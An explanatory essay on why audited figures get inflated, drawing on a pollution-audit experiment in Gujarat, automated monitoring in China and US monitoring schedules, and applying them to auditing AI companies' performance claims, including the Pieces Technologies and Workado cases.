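A company gains by deliberately inflating a figure if the extra income exceeds the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose an inflated rate wins a retailer's chatbot vendor $500,000 of extra business, and the regulator audits 5% of vendors and fines those it catches $1 million. The expected penalty is $50,000, a tenth of the gain. To remove the incentive, the regulator would have to audit half of all vendors or raise the fine to $10 million. Kaplow and Shavell favour the highest fine an offender can pay, because raising a fine costs less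 than making more inspections. But a small vendor may be unable to pay $10 million, in which case the regulator would have to pay for more audits.

Audit errors further weaken the incentive to report accurately. If an audit misses 25% of inflated figures and wrongly flags 10% of accurate ones, inflating a figure raises an audited vendor's chance of a fine from 10% to 75%. That is an increase of 65 percentage points, compared with 100 if audits made no errors. Auditing half of the vendors would then deter only those who stand to gain less than $325,000 from inflating their figures.

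### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. On paper, the safeguards are strong. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off those that file false reports. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

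Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a package of reforms:

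- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

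Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

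| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones, so the drop was not due to better auditors joining the scheme.

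About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers believe the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had records of violations and other samples from them were also high.

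The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The worst polluters had cut their pollution, but generally not enough to comply. This is probably because accurate reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When its inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. For factories less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10%.

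The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed factories just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. The parts also depend on each other. A fixed fee does little if the factory can still choose its auditor, and without back-checks, auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately.

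Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the back-checkers could begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. About three in ten factories submitted no audit, with or without the reform, and the dirtiest factories had the most reason not to submit one.

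### Automatic monitors in China

The Chinese government took a different approach with air pollution reports, which had come from local officials whose superiors judged them on pollution. From 2014, automatic stations began to send the readings instead.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution that cities reported just before and just after their monitoring stations became automatic. Automating a station should not change the air itself, so a sudden rise in reported pollution suggests that the earlier figures were too low. Across 654 stations, reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

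The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) puts the rise at 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, about 30% of the average after automation. It reports increases in more than 70% of the 123 cities, but they were statistically clear in only 33.

Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities, where officials probably had more to hide. New instruments that read higher than the old ones would also produce a jump, but they would not easily explain this difference between cities. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the earlier figures had led some to protect themselves too little.

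### Monitoring on a known schedule in the United States

An accurate instrument can give a misleading average if people know when it is running. The US Environmental Protection Agency allows many stations to measure particle pollution only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. Counties that break the air-quality standard face stricter rules for factories and may lose federal highway money.

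*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite observations to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around stations that measured only one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit. There was no gap around stations that measured every day, and it disappeared when a one-day-in-six station closed, so the weather and satellite error are unlikely explanations.

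Local governments probably played a part. Zou found that on days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents and businesses to pollute less. Daily monitoring would have prevented the problem, but it costs about $41,000 a year per station instead of $21,000. Measuring less often saved $12 million a year across roughly 600 stations.

Local governments may also skip air-quality measurements when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested for this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, collected 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. The researchers chose that monitor because people already suspected a deliberate shutdown, so it is not typical.

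A rule about missing data can remove the incentive to withhold it. Zou told Resources Radio that when a power plant's data are too incomplete, regulators in the US Acid Rain Program fill the gaps with the plant's highest recent reading. Switching off a monitor therefore makes the plant look worse. An overseer of chatbots could similarly count every conversation with a missing record as unresolved. If 50 of 1,000 records were missing and the chatbot resolved 665 of the other 950 conversations, the operator would have to report a resolution rate of 66.5% instead of 70%.

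### From factories to AI operators

The incentives carry over easily to AI. Meta chose EY to assess its moderation figures, just as a factory in Gujarat chose its auditor. This doesn't suggest that EY was lenient, but an overseer can't rule out leniency by reading the report. A second team could do so by repeating a randomly chosen part of the auditor's work.

In a trial with chatbots, an industry body could collect a fee from 50 operators and assign each an auditor at random. Suppose one auditor follows up with 200 silent customers and reports that the chatbot solved 160 of their problems, or 80%. A second team then contacts 40 of those customers, chosen at random, and finds that the chatbot solved 24 of their problems, whereas the auditor had recorded 32 as solved. The industry body now has a reason to question the 80%. The auditor also had a reason to be careful, knowing that this check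 might happen.

Such back-checks are harder to do on AI systems than on chimneys. Two engineers using the same instrument should get nearly the same reading from a chimney, but two reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a chatbot's answer solved a problem. The system may also have changed since the first review. Back-checks are better suited to confirming that a refund reached a customer's bank account than to confirming that an answer was helpful.

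China's solution for air-quality reporting only partly applies to AI systems. An operator could automatically send its chat logs to an outside body so that its staff couldn't edit them later. But the logs wouldn't show whether a customer who stopped replying got her refund, whereas an air-quality monitor measures pollution directly.

Random assignment also depends on the number of companies. It worked in Gujarat because hundreds of similar factories needed similar audits. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and an auditor may need months to understand one company's systems. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning or rotating auditors over periods longer than a year. They expect large, well-known audit firms to have more of a reputation to protect, but cite recent American financial history as evidence that reputation alone does not keep reports reliable.

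Penalties may be the biggest difference between pollution regulation in Gujarat and the oversight of AI systems. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that sometimes cut off a factory's power. Most AI performance figures have no legal minimum, so an operator that accurately reports a poor resolution rate may lose only sales. A regulator can still act if a published figure deceives buyers.

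### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four Texas hospitals used its products. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement the AI has made up. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number as a percentage.

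A rate that low is very hard to establish. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. If they checked 10,000 and the true rate was ten times the advertised one, they would have a 37% chance of finding no severe errors. The result also depends on what counts as severe. An invented allergy and an invented date for a routine visit are both hallucinations, but a company could reasonably count only the first as severe.

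Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated under the state's consumer protection law. According to his office's release, he found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' safety. This is a weaker finding than a measured error rate would have been.

In September 2024, the two sides settled. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how much to rely on the products. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that Pieces did not have to pay anything.

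Pieces denied any wrongdoing and, as Healthcare Dive reports, maintained that its error rate was accurate. It also publicly disputed the attorney general's press release. The settlement did not resolve whether the state's doubts about the figure were justified, so hospitals still don't know how often the software makes a severe error.

### Workado

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had stronger evidence against Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate and said it had been developed with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. In independent tests on general text, the detector had been 53% accurate.

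If half of the texts in a test are AI-written, guessing will be right about 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 53% is close to useless. A detector could still score 98% on academic abstracts and 53% on everything else. The dispute was thus partly about which texts the accuracy figure covered, because customers who wanted to check a blog post were relying on a figure that may have described other kinds of writing.

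The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how effective such products are without competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, notify customers about the order and send compliance reports to the FTC. Workado accepted the order without admitting or denying the allegations, as is usual in FTC settlements.

Anyone can test Workado's detector on text of known origin. To check Pieces, an investigator needs patients' records and clinicians who can compare them with the AI's summaries. This difference may explain why the FTC could cite a competing figure for Workado. Regulators will probably find it easiest to act against products that outsiders can test, even though a false figure about a hospital system can do more harm.

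Neither company paid a fine, so each could keep what it had earned from the disputed claim. In the expected-penalty calculation, the penalty was mostly legal fees, bad publicity and the new duties. A company that breaks an FTC order can face civil penalties, which makes a second false claim riskier than the first.

### Who chooses and pays for AI audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, which now include ChatGPT, to have an independent audit every year. To limit conflicts of interest, an audit firm may not have sold the company related consulting services in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company still selects and pays the auditor.

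| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The platform |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The platform |
| What the auditor can see | The factory, on three visits a year | The factory, on three visits a year | Relevant data and premises |
| Routine back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None required |
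| Who gets the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | Authorities in full, and the public with confidential parts removed |

Under the European system, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, as industrial plants did in Gujarat before the reform. An auditor can work for the same platform for up to ten years, compared with three in Gujarat. Publishing the audit reports is an advantage, because researchers and competitors can look for mistakes. The European Commission can also investigate and fine platforms itself, so an auditor who approves a bad report runs some risk of being exposed.

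Annual audits have not yet made platforms' figures consistent. The gaps that Trujillo and colleagues found between the EU database and YouTube's and Snapchat's reports date from 2025, although both companies have been subject to the audit requirement since 2023. The gaps alone don't show that an auditor missed them, since an audit comes out well after the period it covers.

In the United States, recent commitments by the largest AI developers are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that hires a lenient auditor, or stops hiring one, would risk little beyond its reputation.

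Two of the signatories had already promised to give outsiders closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

Evaluators who work inside a company, as METR did for 11 weeks at Anthropic, can see records that customers and regulators cannot. But the auditors in Gujarat could measure the smoke directly at the chimney, and many still reported false numbers. Embedded evaluators will be more credible if the company cannot choose them on its own, dismiss them over an unwelcome finding or decide what they publish.
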